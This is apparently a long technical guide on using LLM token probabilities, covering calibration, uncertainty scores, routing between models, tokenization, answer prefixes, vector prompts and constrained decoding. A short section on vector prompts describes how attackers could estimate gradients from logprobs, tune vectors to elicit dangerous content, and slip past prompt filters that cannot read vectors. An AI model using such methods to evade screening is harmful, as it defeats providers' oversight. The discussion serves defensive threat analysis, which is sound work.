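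Both models could state the correct odds in conversation, so missing knowledge does not explain the result. The test is weak evidence about factual questions because it is small and a coin flip has no right answer. But it does show that a token's probability cannot be read as a forecast. If a user asks a model to simulate 1,000 patients, of whom 10% should have a side effect, the logprobs give no assurance that about 100 will have one.

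Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, is another cause of poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, should be well calibrated. If it gave 70% to answers that were right 60% of the time, it could lower its training loss just by reducing those probabilities, and training tends to find such easy improvements. This argument no longer applies once later training rewards the model for other things, such as replies that people prefer.

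Müller and colleagues measured the effect on open-weight models from five developers. They asked the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not that letter was correct. Mistral's models were an exception. Because the study compares finished models, it cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

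The authors call this pattern polarisation, and it is worse than ordinary overconfidence. If a model gives 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time and 0.65 to answers that are right 60% of the time, a developer can rescale the scores to match those rates. If it gives 0.99 to every answer, the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and no rescaling can restore that distinction.

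### Ten runs of a reasoning model

A reasoning model's final-token probability can fail to reflect uncertainty that arose in the trace, as the earlier Canberra and Sydney runs showed. Suppose six of ten runs end with A and four with B, each with a probability of 99% on the final token. The model's overall probability of answering A is then about 60%, even though each run gave its own answer 99%.

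Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 99% is the probability of the answer given one particular trace. The 60% averages over the traces the model might have written. If the B runs give A their remaining 1%, that average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 83%. Even a precise 60% would describe only the model's answers and would still need to be checked against the truth.

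*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) preregistered a comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence. But once a model had written something like "therefore the answer should be: C", its earlier words strongly biased the probability of the final letter, which disrupted the comparison.

Müller and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model family. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral committed to one option early in the trace, and the probability over their final answer letters became concentrated on a single letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in much longer traces, and their probabilities stayed spread out and fairly well calibrated. A developer therefore cannot assume that a method tested on one reasoning model will work on another.

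Scores computed from the whole trace avoid relying on the final token but have other weaknesses. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), four logprob scores were above 0.8 whether the answer was right or wrong, and their rank correlation with correctness was only 0.17. Calibration error also grew with each reasoning step, though early steps had to be judged by whether the final answer was right. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports a length effect that can be mistaken for a signal of correctness. Other researchers had found that reasoning models' shorter traces are more often correct, so a confidence score that merely falls with length would look informative. A useful test of such a score is whether it predicts correctness better than a token count does.

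### Alternatives to logprobs

| Method | What the developer needs | Answers generated per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Logprobs | 1 | Nearly constant in many post-trained models |
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Often about 10 | Misses errors that the model repeats |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1, plus a question about it | Separates right from wrong poorly |
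| Conformal prediction | Any score, plus labelled examples | Depends on the score | A poor score produces long lists of answers |

**Semantic entropy**, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, as in the ten-run example. The program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, often with the help of another language model, and computes the entropy over the groups. Six answers in one group and four in another give 0.67 nats, and ten in one group give zero. The method needs no logprobs, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it always needs several samples. A simpler version uses the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence, which is 60% for the six-four split.

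Müller and colleagues tested this simpler version on instruction-tuned and reasoning models, using 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. It was the only one of their four methods whose scores consistently matched accuracy. The others were the model's stated confidence, the probability of the word "True" when the model judges its own answer, and a product of token confidences that shrank towards zero in any long answer.

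Nakkiran and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. In their tests, agreement between samples was well calibrated for base models that answered in a word or a sentence, but not after instruction tuning or with step-by-step reasoning. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues had the models judge each multiple-choice option separately, and summarised the results by the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model that is right 50% of the time at 70% confidence and 70% of the time at 90% would have a perfect correlation and still be overconfident. The safest reading is that agreement between samples ranks answers well, but that developers should calibrate it like any other score.

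Token probabilities from a single answer can match or beat sampling, particularly when answers are short. Moslonka and colleagues averaged the token entropies of one answer and trained a small statistical model to weight them. On trivia questions, their score had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.86 for four models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.81. Their score took about 80 microseconds to compute, while SelfCheckGPT took at least ten seconds. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average and the highest token entropy in one answer. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that need several samples.

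These findings are compatible with those of Müller and colleagues, whose models wrote several hundred to several thousand tokens per response. The two single-answer studies also measured how well a score detects errors, which requires only a good ranking. Uncertainty methods of this kind can't catch an error that the model makes every time with high probability, such as a false fact it learned in training, and sampling ten answers would only repeat the mistake.

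**Stated confidence** is the easiest estimate to obtain and often the only one available for a closed model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what this confidence measures. Four non-reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Calibrated logprobs separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical ratings. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 in more than 98% of cases.

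The ratings were usually better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, and four reasoning models showed the same pattern. An application could use the ratings to guess when a model will decline to answer, but it should not show them to users as the chance of being correct.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, found a similar contrast. They had GPT-4o mini grade 96,800 journal articles from one to four stars and compared the grades with the average quality of each department's research. When they weighted each possible grade by its token probability (0.6 on three stars and 0.4 on four gives 3.4), the match improved slightly. When they instead asked the model to state the probabilities in a table of percentages, the match became substantially worse.

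**Conformal prediction** returns a set of answers instead of a score for one. Suppose a developer wants sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, and has 99 questions with known answers. For each question, the developer subtracts the model's probability for the right answer from 1. The cut-off is the 90th smallest of these values, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the cut-off is 0.80, each future set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. For the capital of Australia, the set would be Canberra and Sydney. A program could act when the set has one answer and ask the user when it has two.

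The 90% is guaranteed even if the model is badly calibrated, as long as the new questions and the 99 were equally likely to arrive in any order. But it is an average over questions, so the sets could contain the right label 98% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets. If a polarised model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.999 on a fifth of the questions, the cut-off has to admit labels with a probability of 0.001 or less, and most sets will contain nearly every label.

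Without logits, a developer can replace each label's probability with its share of ten sampled answers. The guarantee still holds, but the scores can only be multiples of 0.1. If the right answer is missing from all ten samples on ten or more of the 99 questions, the cut-off reaches 1 and every set must include every possible answer, which is useless for multiple choice and impossible for open questions.

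### A router between two models

A model cascade tries a small model first and passes some queries on to a larger one. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the average cost per query as c₁ + D × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the small and large models and D is the share of queries passed on. If the small model costs 1 and the large one 10, passing on 30% of queries costs 4 per query on average. With these costs, the cascade saves money over always using the large model only if D is below 90%, because every query also runs the small model.

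The router needs one number per answer, and the common scores disagree about which answers are doubtful. The table gives three invented answers.

| Answer | Sequence logprob | Average logprob | Lowest token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, each with probability 0.90 | −0.53 | −0.105 | 0.90 |
| 40 tokens, each with probability 0.98 | −0.81 | −0.020 | 0.98 |
| 40 tokens, 39 at 0.999 and one at 0.10 | −2.34 | −0.059 | 0.10 |

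The 40-token answer has no low-probability token, but its sequence logprob makes it look more doubtful than the short answer because it has more tokens. The average corrects for length but makes the short answer look the most doubtful of the three. It also hides the token at 0.10, which might be the name or date the user asked for. The lowest token probability reveals that token, though it would also flag an unusual but harmless word.

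Gupta and colleagues observed both length biases in translations by FLAN-T5, a family of small Google models from 2022. They then tried quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the minimum, and found that no single quantile worked best on every task. So they trained a small network on all the quantiles, together with the sum and the average. Its target was 1 only when the large language model was right and the small one was wrong. This target is better than uncertainty alone, because using the large model doesn't help on questions that neither model can answer.

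They judged each rule by the quality of the answers across all values of D, compared with passing queries on at random. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the sequence logprob was 13% worse than random, the average logprob was 4% better, and the learned rule was 15% better. The models answered so few questions correctly that this 15% amounts to about one percentage point. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the learned rule was 10% better than random and the two simple scores were slightly worse. But on film reviews, all the rules were only about 1% better than random, and on questions in Swahili, the sequence logprob beat the learned rule. Adding hidden states from both models usually helped a little more.

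A developer building such a router would first run both models on perhaps 1,000 past queries with known answers and compare several thresholds. Suppose that at one threshold the router keeps 70% of queries, on which the small model is right 95% of the time and the large one would be right 97% of the time. On the other 30%, the small model is right 40% of the time and the large one 75%. The cascade is then right 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 89% of the time, at a cost of 4. The large model alone would be right about 90% of the time, at a cost of 10. Sending a random 30% of queries to the large model would also cost 4 but give 82% accuracy, so choosing queries by their score adds seven percentage points.

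If the small model reasons before it answers, its final logprob may be close to zero for every query and so fail to show which answers are uncertain. Sampling ten answers would provide an uncertainty estimate, but at these prices ten small runs cost as much as one run of the large model, so there would be no reason to have a router. Running the small model twice and sending the query to the large model when the answers disagree would cost 2 + 10D, where D is the fraction of queries on which they disagree, and might still be worthwhile.

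### When the estimate stops working

A threshold depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of question on which the developer calibrated it. A provider can change the model without changing its name, and the program will keep running without an error even though the threshold may no longer suit it. The easiest precaution is to use a fixed, dated version of the model where one exists, as Toney-Wails and Wails did with GPT-4.1, but this only postpones the problem because providers retire old versions.

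Missing logprobs can cause the most dangerous failure, because a program that fills in a logprob of zero when the list is empty will treat every such answer as certain. The developer whose logprobs disappeared after adding a JSON schema to GPT-5.1 could have had this problem. The program should stop or pass the case on when it receives no list or fewer candidates than it requested.

A developer can detect other changes without checking any answers, by sending the same few hundred prompts every day and recording the share of answers that score above 0.99 and the number of tokens per answer. Small daily differences are normal. If the share jumps from 40% to 90% overnight, the new model is probably polarised. If the same text takes more tokens than before, the tokenizer has changed and old sequence logprobs are no longer comparable with new ones.

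The share of queries that a router passes on is another useful signal, though people may misread it. If an update pushes every score towards 1, the share might fall from 30% to 5%. The change looks like an improvement because costs drop, but checking the answers would show that it isn't.

Checking whether the confidence scores are still accurate requires newly labelled answers. Suppose answers scored at 90% used to be right 90% of the time. If 80 out of 100 newly checked answers with that score are right, the shortfall is more than three standard errors and almost certainly real. The same shortfall in a sample of 20, with 16 right, could easily be chance. The sample must include answers that the program acted on, because staff mainly see the cases it passed to them and would miss errors that now receive high scores.

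Confidence scores can become less reliable when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. When Moslonka and colleagues trained their detector on trivia questions and tested it on a different question set, its AUROC fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.65–0.73. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated where they were more accurate, so harder questions are likely to make both the answers and the confidence scores less reliable. A company that launches a new product or enters a new country should therefore calibrate again on the new queries. Until then, or whenever one of the checks fails, the program can send every case to the larger model or to a person, which costs more but does not depend on the score.

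## Controlling what the model receives: tokens, answer prefixes and vector prompts

A program can use logprobs to judge an answer after the model writes it. It can also influence the answer beforehand by controlling the model's input. It can choose how to split the text into tokens, write the first words of the reply, or supply vectors that don't correspond to any token.

### When a prompt ends inside a token

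Most current models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build one, developers start with single bytes, merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary is full. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so each text has one standard split into tokens. Training normally uses only that split.

A space at the end of a prompt can change which word a model predicts next. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model assigned a probability of 0.98 to " one" and completed the proverb about the one-eyed man. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and the model continued with "ills of the world".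 GPT-2 has a single token for " one" that includes the leading space, so it had learned that a separate space token is almost never followed by "one".

This is the prompt-boundary problem, in which adding correct text to a prompt can make the right continuation less likely. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. The small model OLMo2-1B assigns " world" a probability of 3% after "Hello", but assigns "ld" only 0.05% after "Hello wor".

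People who write in English rarely notice the problem of prompts that end partway through a token, because a prompt that ends with a complete word and no space also ends at a token boundary. Chat products avoid the problem too, since a special token separates the user's message from the reply. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for natural text where it does arise. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, six of the seven tokenizers they examined merged at least half of all punctuation marks with the character that followed. In Python, for example, "():" is often one token, so a prompt that ends in "()" stops partway through it.

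Xu and colleagues then asked models to repeat a sentence and supplied the beginning of the repetition. Qwen3-32B continued the Chinese text correctly 15% of the time when that beginning ended inside a token, and 94% of the time when it ended at a token boundary. For code, the figures were 5% and 88%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, possibly because they had learned more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text.

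### Turning a token model into a character model

The simplest repair is token healing. The server removes the last token of the prompt and allows only next tokens that begin with the removed text. In the proverb, it would remove the lone space and let GPT-2 generate " one". But removing one token isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Without the "l", the prompt still ends in " wor", and the most likely token that fits is "l" again, so the model produces "worlwide".

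An exact repair covers every token sequence whose text begins with the prompt, including those whose last token runs past the end of the prompt. Vieira and colleagues count 36,608 of these for "Hello, worl", but the one that ends in " world" has 98.2% of their combined probability. The server picks a sequence at random according to these probabilities and then generates tokens as usual.

The same method gives the probability of the next character. Suppose that after "Hello," a model gives " world" a probability of 0.30, " worldwide" 0.01 and " work" 0.02, and gives almost no probability to other tokens that fit "Hello, wor". The first two tokens continue with "l" and have a combined probability of 0.31, out of a total of 0.33 for all three. The next character is therefore "l" with probability 0.31 ÷ 0.33 = 0.94 and "k" with probability 0.06. By repeating this calculation, a program can use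 a token model as if it were a character model.

The number of token sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, so Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable groups. With eight groups, their results were very close to those of a more exhaustive calculation, but Llama-3.1-8B processed only about 27 bytes per second on one graphics processor.

Hayase and colleagues developed ByteSampler, a method that needs less computation. In BPE, text far enough from the end of the prompt has only one valid split into tokens, so only the last few tokens can vary. ByteSampler ignores sequences that the tokenizer could never produce, and models assign those sequences little probability. On random 100-character excerpts, repairing the boundary took an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation. With ByteSampler, OLMo2-1B predicted the next character of English text correctly 81.6%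 of the time, compared with 71.6% with token healing and 29.5% with no repair. In the repetition test of Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with ByteSampler scored 100% on Chinese, German and code.

This repair uses probabilities from the whole vocabulary, so a customer who receives only 20 logprobs cannot do it exactly. A provider can run it on the server for every customer without exposing any tokens.

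### Choosing a different split

Despite the boundary problem, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Broken Tokens?* that instruction-tuned models read unusual token splits fairly well. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance when the prompt was split into randomly chosen smaller tokens, and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

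These results are compatible with the boundary problem, because models can read an unusual split more easily than they can continue one. A chat model reads the oddly split prompt and begins a new reply in standard tokens. Base models, which continue the prompt directly, produced garbled text. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models treat the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitate them.

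Some unusual ways of splitting text into tokens improved results. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which match billions, millions, thousands and units. This change alone raised the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting code into single characters raised the model's accuracy at choosing the right description of a program from 68.6% to 82.9%. The model also got better at counting letters (66.5% to 73.5%) and at inventing phrases for acronyms (49.7% to 57.4%).

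A developer could use these splits through an interface that accepts token numbers. Character-level prompts would be roughly 4.5 times as long, because English text averages about 4.5 characters per token. The researchers measured the gains on one small model, using tasks they chose because spelling or digit position mattered. Larger models may gain much less.

A text can be split into tokens in many ways, and its true probability is the sum over all of them. If the vocabulary is a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, the word "cab" has four possible splits. Programs normally score only the standard split. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated how much this leaves out for GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model. The full sum usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, and by up to about 2% on transcribed speeches. On Wikipedia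 text, it lowered GPT-2's result from 1.1076 to 1.1026 bits per character. Over 1,000 characters the difference is 5 bits, a factor of 32 in the probability of the whole text, but much of this would cancel when a program compares two similar texts.

Vieira and colleagues report a much larger gap for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.66 to 0.53 bits per byte, and explain that the most probable split was often not the standard one. They tested only 4,000 bytes from one collection of Wikipedia articles, while the 2023 study covered many kinds of text but used older models. The size of the gap for current models is therefore uncertain, and developers who compare the probabilities of texts with many rare words should measure it.

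### Writing the start of the answer

An answer prefix is text from the developer that the server places after the marker that opens the model's turn. The model processes this text as if it had written it and predicts what follows. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows how to get a reply that contains only Python. The developer starts the reply with the line that opens a Python code block, and sets the marker that closes the block as a stop sequence, a string at which generation ends. This prevents the model from adding an introduction before the code or an explanation after it.

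An answer prefix determines only the part of the reply that it contains. If the prefix is an opening brace, the model can still omit a field or write a number as text.

A program can regenerate only the faulty end of a reply by checking the text as it arrives, cutting it where the fault begins and sending the part before the cut back as a prefix. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the program detects the error using a lookup table. The program cuts the reply after "is" and asks the model to continue. With the probabilities in the earlier example, each new sample has a 64% chance of being Canberra, and three new samples have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The program must sample at random, because greedy decoding would give the same continuation every time.

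The cut can create a prompt-boundary problem in the middle of the reply, where no special token separates the prefix from the model's continuation. In English, the program should cut just before a space. In code or Chinese, it needs access to the token boundaries, unless the server repairs them. Anthropic's API returned an error for any prefix that ended in a space. Developers can easily make this mistake. MemberJunction's *Assistant Prefill & Stop Sequences Guide*, for users of a software toolkit, suggests the prefix "The answer is: " with a space at the end.

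Answer prefixes are harder to use with reasoning models, because the answer should follow from the model's reasoning. Anthropic did not allow prefixes when its extended thinking mode was on. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* lists an experimental field that lets a developer supply the reasoning as well as the start of the answer. The developer can then make the two consistent, but has to write or save the reasoning.

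Where a provider has removed prefixes, as Anthropic has, the best replacement depends on what the prefix was for:

- To fix a format, developers can use an output schema, which also prevents missing fields and inconsistent data types, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.
- To skip an introduction, they can forbid it in the system prompt and have the program delete any that still appears.
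- To continue half an answer, they can put the accepted half in a user message and ask for the rest. The model may repeat or reword the text at the join, so the program has to check it. For long documents it is often safer to request each part separately, so that a fault spoils only one part.

Some software hides the change from developers. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, adds a user message when a conversation ends with the model's own words and the model does not accept prefixes. This prevents the request from failing, but the model starts a new reply instead of finishing the old one. A program that joins the prefix to the new reply could produce a broken document without any error message.

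### The case for vector prompts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for letting customers send vector prompts as well as text. They work at Salesforce, a business software company, and presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their argument has five premises:

1. Companies need to adapt one general model to many tasks that change often.
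2. Fine-tuning suits a few stable tasks, because every change requires more training, testing and deployment.
3. Text prompts stop improving after a modest number of examples, and long ones are fragile and expensive to run.
4. Vector prompts keep improving as the number of examples grows.
5. Customers can use vector prompts without access to the model's weights, and accepting them does not fundamentally increase the risk of leaks.

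The first two are reasonable descriptions of business use, though the paper does not measure the costs. For the third and fourth, Yang and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B Instruct on SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews with five labels from very negative to very positive. They varied only the number of labelled examples available for improving the prompt. As that number grew, accuracy stayed about the same with a text prompt written by a person, rose and then levelled off with a prompt revised by the program TextGrad, and kept rising over the whole range with the vector prompt. The paper plots these results but does not state the accuracies in its text.

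Yang and colleagues tuned the vectors with gradients, which show how a small change to each number would affect the model's error. Computing gradients requires working backwards through the model's weights, which an API customer would be unable to access. They therefore call the result a "diagnostic upper bound" and accept that methods without gradients generally perform worse, though their test does not measure how much worse.

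A prompt of 32 vectors, the length used in another experiment, contains 131,072 numbers in this model. A customer who tested each number separately would need more than 131,072 queries to estimate the gradient for one example. Practical methods test far fewer directions of change, but this gives them less information about the gradient.

The test also varies both the kind of prompt and the method used to improve it. TextGrad improves a text prompt using written feedback from a language model, while the vectors were trained with exact gradients, so the plateau could come from the weaker method instead of the limits of text. A fairer test would give both kinds of prompt the same number of ordinary queries and no gradients. It would also include more than one task, since a rule for separating "negative" from "very negative" may be unusually hard to put into words.

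Yang and colleagues also show that the model attends to many of the learned vectors but to little of a text prompt. This suggests that the model uses the vectors differently from text, but attention patterns alone do not show that it follows them more reliably.

The case for accepting vector prompts is strongest for open-weight models. A customer could tune the vectors with gradients on its own copy of the model, then send them to a company that hosts the same model. For a closed model, the provider could run the tuning, as it does for fine-tuning, and store the vectors for the customer.

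### Whether vector input leaks more

In their argument about leakage, Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send queries and see only the outputs, while the provider limits and monitors the queries. Vector input adds nothing to the output, so they conclude that it does not increase the information an attacker could observe in principle. They accept that an attacker might find that information faster with vector input, and they do not claim a formal proof. Later in the paper, however, they call vector and text prompts "risk-equivalent" under comparable access.

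That does not follow, because the upper bound on the information outputs can carry is very loose. A 500-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most 500 × 16.6 = 8,300 bits, about one kilobyte. Security depends on how much of that capacity an attacker can use. If vectors let an attacker learn the same facts with a tenth of the queries, a limit of 10,000 queries a day protects the model no better than a limit of 100,000 would without vectors.

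Vector input also allows a wider range of prompts. Each position in a text prompt holds one of about 100,000 tokens, and the provider can test the model on typical combinations. Vectors can take values that never occurred in training, and the model may respond with text that no ordinary prompt would produce.

Customers need to know how many numbers to send for each vector, so if the provider accepts vectors at the model's own width, its documentation reveals that part of the model's architecture. The provider could avoid this by accepting shorter vectors and converting them on the server.

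The threat model leaves out three further risks:

- **Logprobs.** An attacker who receives them can change one input number slightly and measure the effect on the output, which gives an estimate of the gradient. Honest customers would want the same measurements to tune their vectors, so a provider that withholds logprobs also makes the interface less useful.
- **Harmful use.** The argument is about information leaking from the model. It does not consider vectors that someone has tuned to make the model produce dangerous content.
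- **Screening.** Filters that read prompts cannot read a vector. The monitoring that the paper assumes would have to rely mainly on outputs. A customer who receives a vector prompt from someone else cannot inspect it for hidden behaviour either.

Vector input does not by itself let customers see weights or hidden states. But a provider would need to measure how much accepting vectors speeds up attacks before treating the two interfaces alike.

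### What survives a change of model

Developers also have to consider how much of their work they would lose when a provider updates its model.

| Change | Token numbers and custom splits | Answer prefix | Vector prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokenizer | The numbers stand for different text | The text still works, but may now end inside a token | Needs tuning again if the embeddings changed |
| New model, same tokenizer | The numbers still work, but any gain needs a new test | Works if the model accepts prefixes | Needs tuning again |
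| New provider | The numbers usually stop working | The text carries over, but the request format may differ | Needs tuning again, often at a different width |

Answer prefixes are the easiest to move between providers because they are ordinary text. Some APIs expect the prefix as a final message from the model, while others also require a flag. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* describes a single flag that works with DeepSeek, Mistral and those Anthropic models that accept prefixes. The flag handles differences in request format but cannot restore prefix support where a provider has removed it.

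Custom splits are portable if the program stores the rule, such as "group digits from the right", and computes the token numbers for each model. If the program stores the numbers instead, an update can make them wrong without causing an error.

A character interface would remove this dependence on tokenizers, because the probability that the next character is "d" means the same thing for every model. This let Hayase and colleagues average the next-byte probabilities of three small models with different tokenizers. The combination scored higher than the best single model on five of seven tasks, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Generating every byte this way is slower than generating tokens, so the method is better suited to comparing models than to writing long replies.

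Vector prompts are the least portable between models. If the new model has a different width, the server can reject the old vectors. If the width is the same, the server may accept them even though the values have a different meaning in the new model, and the output may get worse without warning. Developers should therefore keep the labelled examples they used to tune the vectors, reserve some for testing, and tune again after each update. If updates are frequent, this repeated work could cancel much of the advantage over fine-tuning.

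## Controlling which token is chosen

After the model computes its logits, the serving software chooses a token. Users can influence this choice with settings that reshape the whole distribution, biases on particular tokens, or rules that determine which tokens the model may write at each step.

### Temperature, top-p and logit bias

Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution, while top-p removes the least probable tokens. The server keeps tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches p, then rescales the kept probabilities to add up to 1. With top-p at 0.9, the Canberra example keeps all three cities, because Canberra and Sydney together reach only 0.881. The end marker is removed, so the reply can no longer be empty.

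The result depends on whether the server applies temperature or top-p first. If it applies a temperature of 2 first, the three cities' probabilities total 0.898, just short of the top-p threshold of 0.9, so the end marker remains a candidate with a probability of 10%. If it applies top-p first, the end marker's probability is zero. Providers should therefore document the order.

A logit bias can remove Sydney and keep Melbourne, which neither setting can do. Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by e^b. A bias of −2 on Sydney lowers its probability from 0.237 to 0.040. Canberra rises to 0.810 and remains 7.4 times as likely as Melbourne. A bias of −100 effectively bans a token. A bias of +100 on both Canberra and Sydney limits the choice to those two and preserves their relative odds, giving probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269.

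Logit bias is the same at every position, which causes most of its failures. If a developer bans the token for "Sydney", the model can't write "Canberra, not Sydney", but it may still produce the word from two smaller tokens. If the developer adds +100 to two labels, the model can never choose the end marker and repeats labels until it reaches the length limit, so the developer has to set that limit to one token. Attackers can also use logit bias to extract information about a model, which gives providers a further reason for caution.

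Logit bias is also clumsy for rules about text. One of O'Reilly's examples is a story that avoids certain letters. To ban the letter e with logit bias, a developer would have to list thousands of tokens that contain it, but could write the same rule as a six-character regular expression, `[^eE]*`.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

Constrained decoding computes a new set of banned tokens at each step from a rule about the whole output. The rule may be a regular expression, such as [0-9]+ for one or more digits. It may be a context-free grammar, which builds larger structures from smaller ones and can therefore describe brackets within brackets. A JSON schema lists the fields of an object and their types, and the software translates it into one of these two forms. The server then repeats five steps:

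1. A parser, a program that checks text against the rule, updates its state. For a regular expression, the state is a position in the pattern. A grammar also needs a stack, which records the structures that are still open. After {"a": [1 the innermost open structure is a square bracket, so a closing bracket may follow but a closing brace may not.
2. The parser finds the allowed tokens. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact condition. A token is allowed if some further text could turn the output into a valid string, and the end marker is allowed only if the output is already valid.
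3. The server sets the logit of every other token to minus infinity. This is the mask, and it makes those tokens' probabilities zero.
4. The softmax renormalises the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. The server samples a token and passes it to the parser.

Suppose a user asks for the atomic number of hassium, which is 108, and the pattern [0-9]+ restricts the answer to digits. *LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, describes an engine developed at Microsoft Research and illustrates this pattern with a vocabulary of twelve tokens: a, ab, an, and, ant, 1, 10, 103, 108, 1e, 1e1 and 1e2. The engine arranges them in a tree by their shared beginnings. It tests "a", finds that the pattern forbids it, and skips the other four tokens that start with "a". It then accepts 1, 10, 103 and 108 and rejects "1e" along with the two tokens below it, so it needs only six tests to check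 all twelve tokens.

Suppose the model gave probability 0.60 to "a" (the start of a sentence), 0.30 to 108 (the correct answer), 0.06 to 103, and 0.02 each to 10 and 1. The mask removes "a", and renormalisation divides the other probabilities by 0.40, which raises 108 to 0.75 and 103 to 0.15. The correct answer is still five times as likely as 103, so the mask has added no information about which number is correct.

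The mask can also introduce an error. After 108, the pattern allows only more digits or the end marker. If the model puts most of its probability on an opening bracket, to add the chemical symbol, it might assign only 0.02 to the end marker and 0.01 to all digits together. Renormalisation raises these to 67% and 33%, so a third of such answers gain a spurious digit. The pattern [0-9]{1,3} prevents this by allowing at most three digits.

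An interface that returns logprobs should state whether it computes them before or after the mask, since 108 has a probability of 0.30 in one case and 0.75 in the other. The total probability that the mask blocked, here 0.60, would be useful too. If it is close to 1, the model would probably have written something that the rule doesn't allow, such as a refusal, without the mask.

A correct mask ensures that any finished output has the right form. As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out, it does not ensure that the output finishes or makes sense. A reply that reaches its length limit can stop in the middle of a JSON object.

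### Tokens that span several grammar symbols

A grammar's symbols, such as quotation marks, colons and strings, often don't match the model's tokens. In a JSON example from Moskal and colleagues, Llama 3's tokenizer uses one token for the closing quotation mark of a field name, the colon, and the opening quotation mark of the value. But it splits the value "THE ULTIMATE", which is a single string in the grammar, into four tokens.

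A simple engine might allow only tokens that fit within one grammar symbol. The model would then have to write the quotation mark, the colon and the next quotation mark separately, a split that was rare in its training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* calls the excluded tokens bridge tokens. It reports that masks that excluded them made a model choose tokens to which it assigned very low probability, and that its reasoning became less accurate. This resembles the prompt-boundary problem, except that the mask causes it repeatedly within a reply.

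Engines can avoid the problem by checking each token byte by byte, even where it crosses from one grammar symbol to the next. Some take shortcuts. SynCode, for example, checks only the first two grammar symbols in a token, which is faster but lets some invalid tokens through. Non-English characters cause another mismatch, because a tokenizer may split one character between two tokens, and an engine that requires whole characters can then reject valid text.

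### What each engine prepares in advance

A naive parser would have to test every token at every step, which means about 128,000 tests for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Engines save time by doing part of this work before generation starts, or by avoiding it:

- **Outlines** turns the rule into an automaton, a network of states, and computes the mask for every state in advance. Looking up a mask is then fast, but complex rules take a long time to prepare.
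- **XGrammar** sorts the vocabulary for each grammar state into tokens that are always allowed, tokens that are never allowed, and tokens that depend on the stack. During generation, it tests only the last group.
- **llguidance** prepares almost nothing for a particular grammar. It walks through the token tree at each step, with ready-made masks for common stretches of text such as the inside of a JSON string.

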